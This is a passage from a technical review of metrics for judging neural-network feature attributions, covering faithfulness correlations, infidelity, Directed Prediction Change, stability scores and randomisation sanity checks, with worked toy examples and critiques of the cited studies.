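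Whether this matters depends on how people use the map. Zhou and Shah, whose beam search produces only rankings, point out that researchers have hardly studied what the values add, and that popular toolkits show only the top few features by default. That is a fair defence of rankings when people only see a list of highlighted words. But the values matter to a loan applicant who is told that income accounted for 90 per cent of the decision, or to an analyst who adds up the attributions of all the words in a sentence.

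Li and colleagues propose two scores that take attribution values into account. Soundness is the share of the total attribution that falls on features the model finds predictive. Completeness is the share of the predictive information that the attributed features hold. This differs from the property of integrated gradients that is also called completeness. To estimate soundness, they add features in batches, from highest attribution to lowest, and treat a batch as non-predictive if it barely raises the model's accuracy. In the example, both features affect the output, so both maps would be perfectly sound and complete. To distinguish the maps, a metric has to compare the size of each attribution with the size of a change in output.

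### Correlating attributions with changes in output

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola made this comparison one feature at a time. Write φᵢ for the attribution of feature i. Their faithfulness correlation for an input x is

corr( φᵢ , f(x) − f(x without feature i) ), taken over all the features i.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola computed the faithfulness correlation for many inputs from several small public data sets, and compared their self-explaining networks with LIME and SHAP. Zhou and Shah's version correlates ranks, so it ignores the sizes of the attribution values. Anyone reading a "faithfulness correlation" in a results table should check whether it was computed from values or ranks.

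Single removals miss interactions. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, extended the idea to groups of features. They were comparing occlusion with four methods that work backwards through the network: gradient times input, integrated gradients, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, and DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a baseline back through the layers. An attribution satisfies their property, Sensitivity-n, if for every set S of n features

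Σ φᵢ over the features in S = f(x) − f(x with S at the baseline).

Sensitivity-n requires the attributions of any n features to add up to the change in output when those features are removed. When n is the total number of features, this is the completeness property of integrated gradients. When n is 1, only occlusion's attributions satisfy it. For a linear model, gradient times input with a zero baseline satisfies it for every n. For a model with interactions, there may be no attributions that satisfy it for every n. For example, suppose f = max(a, b) with a = b = 1 and a zero baseline. Removing either input alone leaves the output at 1, so Sensitivity-1 requires attributions of (0, 0). Removing both lowers the output to 0, so Sensitivity-2 requires the attributions to add up to 1.

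Researchers therefore measure how nearly the property holds, by correlating the two sides of the equation over many sets of the same size. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, made this their definition of faithfulness:

corr( Σ φᵢ over S , f(x) − f(x with S at the baseline) ), taken over sets S of one fixed size.

Bhatt and colleagues introduced the correlation metric alongside ways of merging several attributions into one. The merged attributions are designed to be simple or stable, not to achieve a high correlation, so the metric was not tailored to them. It does require sampling, because an input with 100 features has about 17 trillion sets of ten. Bhatt and colleagues warn that a random sample may give an inaccurate estimate.

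Correlation also ignores much of the information in the attribution values. Doubling every attribution leaves it unchanged. So does adding 100 to every attribution, because each set has the same number of features and its sum rises by the same amount. In the example with a and b, removing one feature at a time gives only two points, which always lie on a straight line, so the map of 0.51 and 0.49 has a correlation of 1. A nearly flat map can still score well when there are more features. If three features have true effects of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a map of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.32 has a correlation of 0.99.

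Some inputs have no score. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that the correlation exists only if both quantities vary. A map that gives every feature the same value therefore has no score. Neither does any map of max(a, b) when features are removed one at a time, because the output never changes. A paper that averages this metric over a test set should report how many inputs had no score and how it handled them.

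### The correlation that random maps win

The monotonicity score, which Zhou and Shah call insertion rank correlation, is a correlation too, but it uses only the order. Luss and colleagues proposed it in 2021, in a paper on explaining predictions through latent features. The tester starts with an empty input, adds the features from least to most important, and computes

rank correlation( output after k features , k ), with k running from 0 to L.

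A score of 1 means that the output rose at every step. In Zhou and Shah's experiment, random rankings scored highest on this metric, at 0.599, followed by the gradient (0.521), integrated gradients (0.468), SHAP (0.458), the beam search (0.423), occlusion (0.396) and LIME (0.342). Among the existing methods, the new metric ranked the gradient first and LIME last, although LIME had the best comprehensiveness and the gradient the worst.

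A correct map can score worse than a wrong one. Suppose the output starts at 0.5, and a sentence has three words that add 0.3, add 0.1 and subtract 0.2. A correct map ranks the opposing word lowest, so the tester adds it first. The outputs are 0.5, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, and the score is 0.4. A map that wrongly ranks the opposing word highest has it added last. The outputs are then 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.7, and the score is 0.8.

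Dropping every feature with a negative attribution and scoring the rest does not fix the metric. Zhou and Shah point out that anyone could then subtract a constant from all the attributions until only the top feature's was still positive, and get a perfect score as long as removing that feature lowers the output. Sorting features by the absolute value of their attributions did not work either, as it barely changed their results. They consider the metric unfit for judging attributions, and their evidence supports that.

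### Infidelity

Yeh and colleagues built infidelity on the work of Ancona and colleagues, with two changes. They allow any random perturbation I, not just a switch to one baseline, and they replace correlation with squared error, which is easier to optimise. The definition is

infidelity = E[ ( Iᵀφ − (f(x) − f(x − I)) )² ].

The product Iᵀφ multiplies each feature's change by its attribution and adds up the results, which gives the change in output that the attribution predicts. The other term is the actual change. For the model 0.9a + 0.1b, removing a or b with equal probability, the correct map scores 0 and the map of 0.51 and 0.49 scores 0.39², or 0.152. Infidelity also penalises the wrong scale, so a map of 9 and 1, which has the right proportions but is ten times too large, scores 33.

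Here φᵢ is the effect per unit of the feature, but many methods report the effect of the whole feature. Ancona and colleagues call the first kind of attribution local and the second global. They illustrate the difference with a model that predicts an investor's capital as 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The second investment has the larger effect per unit, but for someone with 100,000 in the first and 1,000 in the second, the first contributes 105,000 and the second 10,000. Both kinds of attribution are correct, so Yeh and colleagues score them in separate tables.

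The attribution with the lowest infidelity comes from a short calculation. Write Δ for f(x) − f(x − I). Multiplying out the square gives

infidelity = φᵀ E[I Iᵀ] φ − 2φᵀ E[I Δ] + E[Δ²].

The slope with respect to φ is zero where E[I Iᵀ] φ = E[I Δ], so if the matrix has an inverse, the best attribution is

φ* = (E[I Iᵀ])⁻¹ E[I (f(x) − f(x − I))].

This is ordinary least squares, the calculation used to fit a straight line to data, without an intercept. The perturbations are the inputs, and the changes in output are the values to predict.

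Now suppose that the perturbation sets one randomly chosen feature to zero. If there are d features, all of them nonzero, E[I Iᵀ] has xᵢ²/d on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the i-th entry of E[I Δ] is xᵢ/d times the fall in output when feature i goes. Dividing one by the other gives

φᵢ* = (f(x) − f(x without feature i)) / xᵢ.

Multiplying by xᵢ to get the effect of the whole feature leaves exactly the occlusion attribution. Yeh and colleagues derive other familiar methods in the same way:

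| Perturbation | Attribution with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| A tiny change to one feature | The gradient |
| One feature set to zero | Occlusion |
| Groups of features set to zero, with the group sizes weighted as in SHAP | Shapley values |
| The whole input moved to a fixed baseline | Any attribution with completeness, such as integrated gradients |
| The whole input moved to a baseline plus random noise | Noisy baseline, a new method |
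| A random square of the image removed | Square removal, a new method |

### Choosing the perturbation chooses the winner

The ranking of methods can change even in a two-feature model. The table shows infidelity scores (lower is better) for f = max(a, b), with a = b = 1 and removed features set to zero. In the middle column, the tester removes a, b or both with equal probability.

| Attribution of (a, b) | One feature at a time | a, b or both | Both together |
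|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), occlusion | 0 | 0.333 | 1 |
| (½, ½), Shapley values | 0.25 | 0.167 | 0 |
| (⅓, ⅓) | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.41 | 0.273 | 0 |

Occlusion gets a perfect score in the first column and the worst score in the other two. In the last column, a lopsided map ties with the Shapley values because only the total matters. None of the usual methods produces the best attribution in the middle column, (⅓, ⅓).

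Yeh and colleagues scored local attributions with the noisy-baseline perturbation and global ones with square removal, the same perturbations their own methods are built on. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, their noisy-baseline method scored 0.51, compared with 1.52 for the next best local method, and their square-removal method scored 0.46, compared with 1.20 for SHAP. On ImageNet, where they didn't run SHAP, square removal scored 0.04, compared with 0.15 for guided backpropagation. SmoothGrad also improved the scores of other methods, lowering the gradient's score on MNIST from 4.12 to 1.84, but on ImageNet it changed no score by more than 0.01.

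The better evidence is the experiment with pictures of birds and frogs, in which the researchers knew roughly which half of the image each model relied on. One model was 90 per cent accurate when it saw only the picture and no better than chance when it saw only the caption, while the other was 98 per cent accurate with only the caption. Ranking the four attributions by infidelity gave the same order as ranking them by the accuracy of the people who used them. Infidelity was 0.00 for the optimal attribution, 0.35 for integrated gradients, 0.38 for the smoothed gradient and 0.55 for the plain gradient. But people gave only 32 answers for each attribution, of which 28, 17, 16 and 15 were right, in the same order. The last three differ by only one answer each, so the experiment shows only that the optimal attribution was better than the rest.

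In a second check, Yeh and colleagues scrambled the final layer of ResNet-50 and computed the rank correlation between the old and new heat maps, ignoring signs. It was 0.28 for square removal and between 0.57 and 0.62 for the other methods. The lower correlation counts in favor of square removal, because a faithful map should change when the model does, but a map can change and still be wrong about the original model.

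### Eight methods as local fits

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) extends the argument from one metric to the methods themselves. It shows that eight attribution methods all fit a linear model to the network around the input. The methods differ in their neighbourhood (the altered inputs used for the fit) and their loss (which determines what the linear model is fitted to match).

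| Neighbourhood | What the fit matches | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise added to every feature | Outputs | C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous inputs |
| Random noise added to every feature | Gradients | SmoothGrad, and the plain gradient as the noise shrinks to nothing |
| The whole input multiplied by a random number from 0 to 1 | Gradients | Integrated gradients, and gradient times input as the number approaches 1 |
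| Features switched on or off | Outputs | LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion |

Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and DeepLIFT don't fit this scheme.

Their central result is a "no free lunch" theorem. However well a linear explanation fits the model in one neighbourhood, there is another in which its largest error is at least d, the worst-case error of the best single linear model over all inputs. The proof finds an input where the explanation's error is at least d and builds a neighbourhood that contains it. If the model is itself linear, d is zero and the theorem places no limit on how well an explanation can fit. The bad neighbourhood may also consist of inputs that don't matter in practice, so one method could still beat another in every neighbourhood that does.

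The experiments are more informative about ordinary use. Han and colleagues trained networks on World Health Organization life-expectancy data and on home-equity loan applications. For 100 test inputs at a time, they altered the features that each method ranked highest or lowest. LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best when the researchers set those features to zero, but SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when they added random noise instead. The pattern held across data sets and models.

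For continuous data, Han and colleagues recommend methods that add noise. They argue that an explanation of a linear model should return the model's weights, and only these methods do so. The others return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. That is a weak reason to reject the others, because the product measures something different, as the two investments show. Han and colleagues' warning about switching features off is more persuasive. If a model computes sin(wx) and wx is a multiple of π, the output is zero whether the feature is present or absent, so an on/off test finds no effect even though the output rises and falls in between.

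There can still be good reasons to choose one perturbation over another. Han and colleagues conclude that a best explanation exists once someone has specified the neighbourhood, and that the neighbourhood should suit the context. A borrower who wants to know whether a slightly higher income would help needs a test with small changes. A doctor who wants to know how much a laboratory result influenced a diagnosis needs a test that removes the result. Yeh and colleagues removed squares from photographs because deleting scattered pixels loses little information when the neighbouring pixels remain. That reason doesn't depend on how well their method scored. Without such a reason, a low infidelity shows little more than that the method and the metric use similar perturbations.

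As with any metric that a method can optimise, a tester who has fixed the perturbation could simply use φ* as the attribution. Its score is also a useful reference point for judging other maps. In the middle column of the max(a, b) table, an all-zero map scores 0.333 and φ*, the best possible map, scores 0.111, so the Shapley values, at 0.167, are three quarters of the way from the all-zero map to the best one. The 0.111 that remains even for the best map is not a fault of any attribution method, because no pair of numbers can reproduce this model's interaction. Infidelity is in squared units of the output, so a score of 0.04 on one network can't be compared with 0.46 on another without these two reference points for each.

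### Sampling noise and Directed Prediction Change

Infidelity is an average over random perturbations, so testers have to estimate it from a sample. *The Directed Prediction Change* (Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2025) measured how noisy the estimate is for classifiers of skin-lesion images by repeatedly drawing samples of 20 to 640 perturbations from a pool of 640 and recomputing the score. The error ranges of different attribution methods overlapped heavily, even though drawing from a shared pool understates the true noise. A small difference in infidelity between two methods may therefore be due to chance.

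Their alternative starts from an ordinary removal curve, which has no random element but treats local attributions unfairly. Suppose a linear model gives a feature a weight of 3 and the feature's value is −1. The gradient, 3, is correct. But replacing −1 with 0 raises the output by 3, so a removal test counts the high ranking as a mistake. On linear models, the gradient scored only slightly better than random attributions in such tests. Directed Prediction Change corrects each step for direction:

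DPC = sign(φᵢ) · sign(change in feature i) · (change in output).

In the example this is (+1)(+1)(3) = 3, so the output moved in the direction the gradient predicted. Iselborn and colleagues compute these values for both removal orders and combine them into one score, where higher is better. A fall in the output is negative in the paper's formula but positive in its worked cases, so anyone who reimplements the metric should first check the signs on a linear model.

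With this correction, the gradient scored much better than the other methods on linear models, and a version of SHAP often scored worse than random on the loan data. The ordinary removal test has the opposite bias, and Iselborn and colleagues suggest using both tests, one for each kind of attribution. The correction works less well on images, where each step changes many pixels at once and the directions of those changes can conflict.

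Iselborn and colleagues also say that Directed Prediction Change measures the same property as infidelity does for small random changes, but the evidence is mixed. Across four models, the rank correlation between the two metrics ran from −0.42 to −0.71 with LIME left out (negative means agreement, because low infidelity is good). Among different settings of LIME it was −0.83, −0.64, −0.07 and +0.70, so on one model the two metrics ranked the settings in nearly opposite orders. The researchers blame infidelity, whose scores lay in a very narrow range. But Directed Prediction Change uses only the order and signs of the attributions. It gives the map with values 0.9 and 0.1 the same score as the map with 0.51 and 0.49, so it can't replace infidelity as a test of the values.

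The new metric's speed advantage also depends on how many attributions are scored per image. Scoring the skin-lesion attributions took 594 seconds on average with the new metric and 4,925 with infidelity, because the new metric needs 40 runs of the model per image and infidelity needs 640. However, the output changes in the infidelity formula don't depend on the attribution, so a tester can run the model on 640 perturbations once and use the results to score every method. The new metric needs another 40 runs for each attribution, because each has its own removal order. Beyond 16 attributions per image, infidelity takes fewer runs, and this study compared thousands of settings. Sharing the perturbations should also make comparisons less noisy, since an unusual sample affects all the methods together. A paper needs to report the uncertainty of the difference between two methods on the same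 perturbations.

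## Measure stability

Infidelity and removal scores compare an attribution with the model's output. Stability scores compare it with the attributions of slightly altered inputs.

*On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) argues that an explanation that is valid for one input should stay roughly valid for nearby inputs. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two patients with the same symptoms, similar backgrounds and the same diagnosis. A clinician would expect the model to have relied on the same factors for both.

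Attribution methods often give very different attributions for similar inputs. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for a tiny change to a photograph of a bull mastiff that would change the gradient map as much as possible. The two photographs looked almost identical and the network's confidence only fell from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the maps were very different.

### Two formulas

Write φ(x) for the attribution of input x, and ‖v‖ for the length of a vector v. The local Lipschitz estimate of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola is

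L(x) = the largest value of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within a distance ε of x.

Max-sensitivity, from Yeh and colleagues, leaves out the division:

max-sensitivity(x) = the largest value of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖, over all x′ within a distance r of x.

Stability can be measured by the distance between the attributions before and after a small change to the input, or by the ratio of that distance to the size of the input change. Lower is better for both. Suppose an attribution moves from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.3, 0.7) when the input moves by 0.05. The distance is 0.424, and the ratio is about 8.5. If the input had to move by 0.1 to produce the same change in attribution, the ratio would be about 4.2, but the distance would be the same.

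Nobody can try every nearby input, so both scores come from a search. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used an optimiser that could run each method up to 200 times per input, or 40 times for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. Yeh and colleagues drew 50 random inputs. Trying more inputs can only reveal worse cases, so a method looks more stable when the tester tries fewer. Although LIME and SHAP had the shorter search, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola still found methods of this kind less stable than gradient methods.

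Part of that instability is probably sampling noise. LIME fits its linear model to a random sample, so two runs on the same input give different maps, and dividing by a tiny input distance magnifies the difference. A tester can measure the noise by running the method twice on the unchanged input.

### Networks trained to be stable

To train their self-explaining networks, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola minimise the usual classification error plus

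λ · ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ(x)‖,

where θ(x) holds the coefficients that serve as the attribution, ∇f is the gradient of the output and J holds the gradients of the features. The penalty is zero when the network behaves, near x, like a linear model with those coefficients. A larger λ gives more stable coefficients and usually costs little accuracy. On MNIST, accuracy was 99.11 per cent with no penalty and 98.7 per cent with the strongest one.

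These networks scored far better on stability than every comparison method. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola could use gradients to search for the networks' worst case but had to search blindly for LIME and SHAP, so the search did not favour the networks. But the comparison mixed local attributions, which report the effect per unit, with global ones. For f = 3x, the coefficient is a local attribution and gradient times input is a global one, and both are correct. The coefficient is 3 everywhere, so its Lipschitz estimate is 0, the best possible score. Gradient times input gives 3x, which moves by 0.3 when x moves by 0.1, so its estimate is 3.

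When a network learns its own features, stable coefficients don't guarantee a stable explanation, because a person reading the explanation sees the features as well as the coefficients. In *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) changed each pixel in a picture of a 9 by at most 0.3, until the picture's 12 learned features resembled those of a 2. The network still classified the picture as a 9 and the coefficients hardly moved, but the explanation now looked like one for a 2. Across the test set, an altered image's features were typically closer to those of an image of another digit than the features of two ordinary images of the same digit are to each other.

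The stability formula for these networks can't detect this, because it divides the change in the coefficients by the change in the features. An attack that changes the features a lot makes the denominator larger and improves the score. Zheng and colleagues also attacked a network that compares each image with stored examples and has fixed coefficients, so its Lipschitz estimate is 0. Before the attack, the stored example closest to a picture of a 2 was another 2, at a distance of 0.23. After the attack, the closest example was a 0, at a distance of 0.94, and the network still classified the picture as a 2.

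### Perfect scores for empty maps, bad scores for correct ones

A constant map gets a perfect stability score, as Yeh and colleagues acknowledged. In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) scored several explanations for stability over time, on a scale where 1 is best, and measured how well a simple model could predict the target from each one's top-ranked features. The constant map scored 1 for stability, but its top-ranked features explained none of the variation in the target, whereas those chosen by gradient times input explained 87 per cent despite a stability score of 0.21.

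A correct map can also get a bad score. The gradient of f = max(0, x) is 0 when x is below zero and 1 when x is above it. Between x = −0.01 and x = 0.01, the Lipschitz ratio is 1/0.02 = 50, and between −0.0001 and 0.0001 it is 5,000. Max-sensitivity stays at 1, which is why Yeh and colleagues preferred it. A map that gave ½ everywhere would get a perfect 0 on both metrics but be wrong on both sides of zero. Many neural networks contain a great number of units with this shape, so their true gradients jump in many places.

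A stability score therefore mixes the faults of the method with the roughness of the model. Khan and colleagues make the link exact for SHAP. If the model's output changes by at most L times the distance between two nearby inputs, the SHAP values change by at most

2√d · L

times that distance, where d is the number of features. (Their full result allows the condition to fail for some pairs of inputs.) With 100 features the limit is 20L, which is loose, but it rises and falls with the model's own L. They proved similar limits for RISE and for methods that remove one feature at a time. In their experiments, all three kinds of attribution became more stable when they made the model smoother.

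Whether this counts against the metric depends on what the map is for. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola consider a classifier that relies partly on background noise, and on different noise in different pictures. Someone debugging the classifier needs a map that shows the noise, so the map has to be unstable. Someone who wants to learn about the objects in the pictures may want a map steadier than the model.

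### Radius, distance and scale

The tester also chooses the size of the neighbourhood. For max(0, x) at x = 0.5, the gradient has a max-sensitivity of 0 at a radius of 0.1 and of 1 at a radius of 0.6.

The distance measure matters as much. If an attribution changes from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51), the Euclidean distance between the two maps is only about 0.03, but the order of the features has reversed, so their rank correlation is −1, the lowest possible value. Other tests count how many of the top-ranked features stay the same. Taking the largest change over a neighbourhood also means that the score can depend on a single odd input, so Bhatt and colleagues proposed averaging the changes instead.

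The scale of an attribution can dominate its max-sensitivity score. Multiplying a model's output by ten multiplies both its gradient and the gradient's max-sensitivity by ten. Yeh and colleagues avoid this by rescaling every map to length 1. Two maps of length 1 can be at most 2 apart, and two unrelated ones will be about 1.41 apart. Yet an appendix table in their paper gives the gradient a max-sensitivity of 2.32 on MNIST, which is impossible for rescaled maps. The main table gives 0.56 for what appears to be the same test. SHAP scores 0.35 in both tables, so it is several times more stable than the gradient in the appendix but less than twice as stable in the main table.

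The appendix table also shows that the scores depend on the model. Yeh and colleagues trained a second network to withstand inputs designed to fool it. On that network, the gradient's score fell from 2.32 to 0.21 and SHAP's from 0.35 to 0.23, though neither method had changed. Some of the gradient's improvement may come only from smaller gradients.

### More noise, more stability

SmoothGrad and C-LIME both work on noisy copies of the input. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved that the two methods converge on the same map as the number of copies grows. They also gave a bound on its Lipschitz constant:

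L ≤ (largest gradient of the model) / 2σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Doubling the noise halves the bound, whatever the model.

The reason is that two nearby inputs produce overlapping clouds of noisy copies. The wider the clouds, the more they overlap and the closer the two averages come. For max(0, x), the smoothed map is simply the share of copies that land above zero:

| Noise σ | Map at x = −0.1 | Map at x = 0.1 | Change | Map at x = 5 |
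|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain gradient) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.496 | 0.504 | 0.008 | 0.69 |

With σ = 10, the map is extremely stable near zero but wrong at x = 5, where the model has a slope of 1 over a wide range on both sides. An author can keep improving a stability score by adding noise, and the score alone won't show when there is too much.

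The published bound is too low. For both max(0, x) and |x|, it limits the smoothed map's rate of change to 0.5/σ. The rate for max(0, x) is at most 0.40/σ, but the rate for |x|, whose gradient switches from −1 to 1 at zero, reaches 0.80/σ there. Doubling the bound to the largest gradient divided by σ covers every case, and the conclusion about noise still holds.

It also applies only to the average over very many copies. With few copies, each map contains sampling error, which more noise can increase. Agarwal and colleagues found in their experiments that maps became stable with fewer copies when σ was smaller.

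### Whether smoothing costs faithfulness

Yeh and colleagues claim that moderate smoothing makes maps more faithful as well as more stable. They tested inputs within 0.1 of the original and smoothed over a radius of 0.2. The table gives max-sensitivity before and after smoothing. The maps for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but not MNIST, are multiplied by the image.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
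|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.86 → 0.23 | 1.15 → 1.15 | 1.16 → 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.77 → 0.22 | 1.08 → 0.90 | 0.93 → 0.48 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.85 → 0.23 | 1.18 → 1.15 | 1.09 → 0.41 |

Infidelity mostly fell too, for example from 15.99 to 13.94 for the gradient on CIFAR-10. The paper's table shows two exceptions to its claim that both scores improved for every method on every data set: the gradient's max-sensitivity on CIFAR-10, and the infidelity of guided backpropagation on ImageNet, which stayed at 0.15.

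A toy function in the paper shows how averaging the gradient can improve both scores. The function rises like a staircase, first with one feature and then with the other. At (20, 11.9) its gradient is (1, 0), and at (20, 12.1) it is (0, 1). The first gradient is zero for the second feature, although raising that feature from 11.9 to 15.9 raises the output from 16 to 18. Averaged over a wide area, the gradient is close to (0.5, 0.5), which is steadier and better predicts the effect of larger changes.

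The general result has the same logic. Yeh and colleagues prove that the infidelity of the smoothed map is at most

C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁)

times the average infidelity of the maps around it. C₁ is small when the model responds to perturbations in much the same way across the neighbourhood, and C₂ is small when the errors of neighbouring maps cancel. Smoothing is guaranteed to help when the fraction is below 1. The paper states the theorem for C₁ up to 0.71, but above 0.25 the denominator is negative and the bound means nothing.

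Kiourti and colleagues found the opposite pattern with a different measure of faithfulness. Among the methods they compared, SmoothGrad was the second most stable but had the lowest faithfulness correlation. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because that correlation is computed by setting pixels to a fixed baseline. This gives an advantage to attributions that measure the effect of the whole feature, which SmoothGrad doesn't. Smoothing probably helps for questions about changes roughly as large as the noise, and an author who claims more than that should report a faithfulness score for each noise level.

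### Attempts to separate the method from the model

Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, survey the formulas and describe two proposals from a 2022 paper by Chirag Agarwal (a co-author of the SmoothGrad bound) and others. Relative stability uses percentage changes:

relative stability = the largest value of ‖(φ(x) − φ(x′)) / φ(x)‖ / ‖(x − x′) / x‖, dividing feature by feature.

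For f = 3x and f = 300x, gradient times input has Lipschitz estimates of 3 and 300. Its relative stability is 1 for both, because a 10 per cent change in x always changes the attribution by 10 per cent. Measuring percentage changes removes the effect of scale but causes problems at and near zero. An attribution that goes from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as a 100 per cent change, and the percentage change in a black pixel with the value 0 is undefined.

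Representation stability compares the change in the attribution map with the change in the network's internal activations, rather than with the change in the input. If a tiny change to the input greatly alters the activations, the map can change too without penalty. A tester without access to the activations has to use the model's raw class scores instead.

Kiourti and colleagues (2025) compare maps only for inputs to which the model responds similarly. Ordinary noise can change the response. Adding up to 0.05 to each pixel of one test image made the network misclassify about half the copies. They instead train a small image generator for each test image to produce near copies whose raw class score stays within a margin δ of the original's. This takes about three minutes for a chest X-ray. Their stability measure is the average distance between the original's map and the copies' maps.

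They tested it on pairs of networks, one trained well and one badly (99.1 and 69.0 per cent accurate on MNIST, for example). Their score ranked the attribution methods in the same order for both networks on all three data sets. The usual sensitivity score was less consistent, ranking integrated gradients last for the good network and fourth for the bad one on CIFAR-10.

A score that isolates the method should give a constant ranking, but the ranking could also be constant because the definition doesn't rescale the maps. A method that produces large numbers will therefore tend to look unstable on any network. Two inputs can also have similar outputs for different reasons. The function max(a, b) gives 1 at both (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), but the correct gradient changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The experiments also used δ = 5, which allows large changes in output. In a two-class problem with the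 other raw score at 0, a fall from 6 to 1 lowers the probability from 0.998 to 0.73.

In 2026 Sengupta and colleagues proposed a reliability index, 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average distance a map moves under some ordinary change. The change may be a little noise, a duplicated feature, retraining or the passage of time. The index is useful because it covers retraining and duplicated features, which neither earlier formula does. But it doesn't measure the method alone, because the paper's own bound on Δ for noise depends on how smooth the model is.

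The results are also hard to trust. MCIR, a method the team had developed earlier, gets a perfect score in every test "by construction". One published value of Δ is negative, which is impossible because Δ is an average of distances. On Norwegian electricity data, random attributions score better than integrated gradients on the part of the index that measures stability over time (0.99 versus 0.51).

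### When a useful attribution cannot be stable

Attributions are commonly used for recourse, which means telling people what to change to get a different decision. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023) proved that, for some models, no attribution can always give such advice and also be stable, meaning that it varies continuously with the input.

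An example with one feature shows why. Suppose a lender's score is |x|, the lender approves anyone who scores 1 or more, and an applicant can change x by at most 1. A positive attribution means the applicant should raise x, and a negative one means they should lower it. At x = 0.5 only raising x works, because −1 is out of reach. At x = −0.5 only lowering it works. If the attribution changes continuously between these two points, it must be zero somewhere, and an applicant there gets no advice even though they could be approved by changing x. An attribution that is useful to every applicant therefore has to jump from negative to positive.

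Stability can still be useful despite the proof, since the conflict in this example occurs at one point and many attributions aren't meant as advice. But a method designed for recourse can score badly on stability because it provides recourse successfully.

### Maps that should change

By contrast, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) required maps to change when the trained network's weights were replaced with random ones and the image was kept fixed. A map that stays the same can't be describing what the network learned. An edge detector, for instance, draws an attractive outline of any object without using the network. The plain gradient passed this test and guided backpropagation failed it.

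Whether a method passes can depend on how the tester compares the maps. In Yeh and colleagues' test with a scrambled final layer, keeping the signs lowered the rank correlation between the old and new gradient maps from 0.57 to 0.17. All five methods then had correlations below 0.2 and passed as a result.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that whether a method gives different maps for a trained and a random network depends partly on the task. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, but a map for a random network that merely responds to pen strokes may highlight it too. When they instead trained a network to tell whether the bottom half of a digit was missing, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for the trained and the random network on intact digits. In another task,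 they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the photograph that determined the label for the trained network, and both photographs for the random one.

These comparisons rely on visual inspection of example maps, but they are enough to show that guided backpropagation responds to the model. They don't show that its maps are informative on ordinary tasks, where Adebayo and colleagues found little change. Yona and Greenfeld conclude more broadly that the test may be so easy to pass that it doesn't help anyone choose between methods.

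Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, raised two further objections. First, maps of pure noise score very well, because two random maps never resemble each other. Second, testers usually randomise from the output layer downwards, which leaves the activations below unchanged. If one part of the image produces an activation of 10 and another 0.1, and the weights above them are random and of similar size, the first part will contribute more to the output about 99 times in 100. A faithful map should therefore keep highlighting that part, but it would lose marks on the test for doing so.

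Together, stability and randomisation tests exclude the least informative maps, such as a constant map, which fails the randomisation test, and pure noise, which fails the stability test. But they can't detect a map that is simply wrong. Reversing the sign of every attribution changes neither score, although the map now shows evidence for the prediction as evidence against it.

In *Sanity Checks Revisited*, Hedström and colleagues proposed two fixes for the randomisation test. The first averages the maps over several noisy copies of the input before comparing them, so that speckle alone can't make two maps look different. The second measures how much more disordered a map becomes once the whole network is random, instead of comparing the maps directly. A method that outputs pure noise no longer passes, because its maps are equally disordered before and after.

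## Test whether the metric itself is reliable

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) applies a distinction from psychological testing to the metrics that score attributions. A test is reliable if its results are consistent, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A kitchen scale that always shows 50 grams too much is reliable but not valid. Checking a metric's validity directly would require correct attributions, which nobody has for ordinary networks. Checking its reliability doesn't require them, and a metric that gives inconsistent results can't be valid.

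### Agreement from image to image

Tomsett and colleagues treat each image as a judge that ranks the attribution methods by their scores. They measure how well the judges agree with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance).

α is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often call a set of judges unreliable if α is below 0.65. When only two methods are compared, and one ranks higher on a share p of a large set of images, α is (2p − 1)². An α of 0.65 then means that the same method ranks higher on about 90 per cent of images, and an α of 0.25 means that it does so on 75 per cent.

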